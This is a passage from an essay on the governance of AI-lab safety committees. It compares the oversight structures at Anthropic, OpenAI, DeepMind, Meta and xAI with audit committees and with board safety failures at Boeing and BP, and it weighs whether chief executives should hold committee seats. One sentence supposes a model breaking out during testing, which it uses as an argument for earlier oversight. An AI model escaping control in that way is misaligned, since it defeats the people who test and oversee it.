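| xAI | Not clearly stated; "risk owners" handle particular dangers | Elon Musk, who controls the parent company |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy. Requiring two people to approve a model is safer than requiring one, provided the second is willing to refuse. The first two officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were cofounders, so they had more standing than an ordinary employee to disagree with Dario Amodei. But they also shared his belief in the company and owned a lot of its stock.

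Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, but neither has to approve each model. The trust's power to choose directors works too slowly to stop an imminent release. It has more effect on whether the chief executive expects to keep the job after a reckless decision.

Google DeepMind's councils include people from outside the team that built the model, but most of them still work for the company that wants to sell it. At Meta and xAI, an independent committee could give advice, but the controlling shareholder could replace directors who insisted on it. OpenAI has the strongest formal check of the five because its committee can halt a particular release without removing anyone. However, the committee may not learn enough to use that power.

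### What audit committees can teach

Company accounts pose a similar problem, because a chief executive who helps choose the auditor can penalize it for finding mistakes. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the audit committee of nearly every listed company to consist entirely of independent directors. The chief executive therefore can't belong, and members can't accept consulting fees from the company.

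The law also puts the committee in charge of hiring, paying and overseeing the outside auditor. The committee must set up a way for employees to raise accounting concerns anonymously, and it can hire its own advisers at the company's expense. The New York Stock Exchange also requires the committee to meet separately with management, the internal auditors and the outside auditor. This lets the outside auditor tell the committee, without executives present, whether their answers were true.

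The evidence that fully independent audit committees prevent bad accounting is mixed. In a 2002 study of large American companies, the accounting scholar April Klein found fewer signs of manipulated profits where audit committees were more independent. The biggest difference was between committees with and without a majority of outsiders, and she found no clear further benefit from removing the last insider. The legal scholar Roberta Romano reviewed the research in 2005 and concluded that it did not support requiring complete independence. Enron's audit committee consisted of outside directors, though the company also paid one of them as a consultant.

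These studies don't settle whether a chief executive should sit on a safety committee. Before the law changed, the last insider on an audit committee was often a former employee or a business partner rather than the chief executive. Accounting also has detailed public standards, while an AI lab writes most of its own safety rules. A safety committee therefore has to judge both whether the lab followed its rules and whether the rules are good enough, which takes more expertise and more inside information than an audit committee needs.

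### Safety committees in dangerous industries

Some companies have had no board committee for safety. In 2015 listeria in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the company's directors because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. Managers had received repeated warnings of contamination, but the board's minutes showed no discussion of them. A Delaware judge used similar reasoning against Boeing's directors in 2021. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before two 737 Max crashes killed 346 people.

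Boeing set up an independent Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019, but a door panel blew off one of its aircraft in January 2024. Before the Texas City explosion in 2005, BP had a committee of outside directors that covered safety, but the Baker panel concluded that the board hadn't ensured effective process safety at the refineries. On the panel's recommendation, BP then appointed an independent monitor to report to the board on the company's American refineries. The monitor's job did not include the Macondo well, which blew out in 2010.

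The committees may still have been useful, since nobody knows how many accidents they prevented. But these failures show that independent directors can miss a danger when nobody tells them about it or when it falls outside their remit. A committee that reviews only finished models, for example, would learn too late about a model that breaks out during testing. OpenAI has not published the full terms of its committee's authority.

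### Should the chief executive have a seat?

A company has good reasons to give its chief executive a seat on its safety committee. The chief executive knows more about the company than any outside director and can quickly explain why a test is late or what a delay would cost. They can also act at once on the committee's decisions, for example by moving engineers from a product to its safeguards. Employees also notice how leaders spend their time. Paul O'Neill made Alcoa's managers take injuries seriously by getting involved himself, which an outside committee couldn't have done for him.

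OpenAI's experience in 2023 supports part of this argument. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman but not enough support among employees and investors to make his removal last. If a committee decides against the chief executive, staff may side with the chief executive. They are more likely to accept a decision that the chief executive helped make.

But a chief executive doesn't need a vote to provide most of these benefits. They can brief the committee, answer questions and leave before it hears from the testers, much as executives do with an audit committee. If the chief executive had a seat, a tester who thought they were rushing a release would have to say so to someone who could fire them. Other members might also soften their questions to a colleague, as Linda Ham's subordinates did at NASA when she summarized the foam analysis.

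Committee membership also makes it harder to tell who is responsible. If a chief executive approves a release and then votes to endorse it as a committee member, the lab has counted one person's judgment twice. Employees may see the chief executive's seat as a commitment to safety or as a way for them to review their own decisions. When judging a leader's behavioral integrity, or how well their actions match their words, a committee seat counts more as a statement than as an action.

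A board can also get inside information from a director who works at the company but isn't the executive the board supervises. In the 2023 dispute, OpenAI's outside directors learned about the problems partly from Sutskever, who was both a director and the company's chief scientist. Today Altman is the only employee on either OpenAI board, according to Not For Private Gain. Removing him from the safety committee made it more independent but left it without a member who sees the company's work every day.

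A lab could fill this gap without putting another executive on the board. The head of testing could report to the committee as well as to management, and could be dismissed only with the committee's approval. The committee could also employ a few technical staff to read test results directly instead of waiting for a summary. In the Thursday case, these staff would see that half of the cyberattack tests were missing before the chief executive decided whether to mention it.

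A chief executive who wants to show a commitment to safety could pay for this staff and give them access to the raw results. The chief executive would spend more money and give up more control this way than by sitting on the committee. The committee would then hear the chief executive's reasons for releasing the model on Thursday and the testers' reasons for waiting, and decide without either present.
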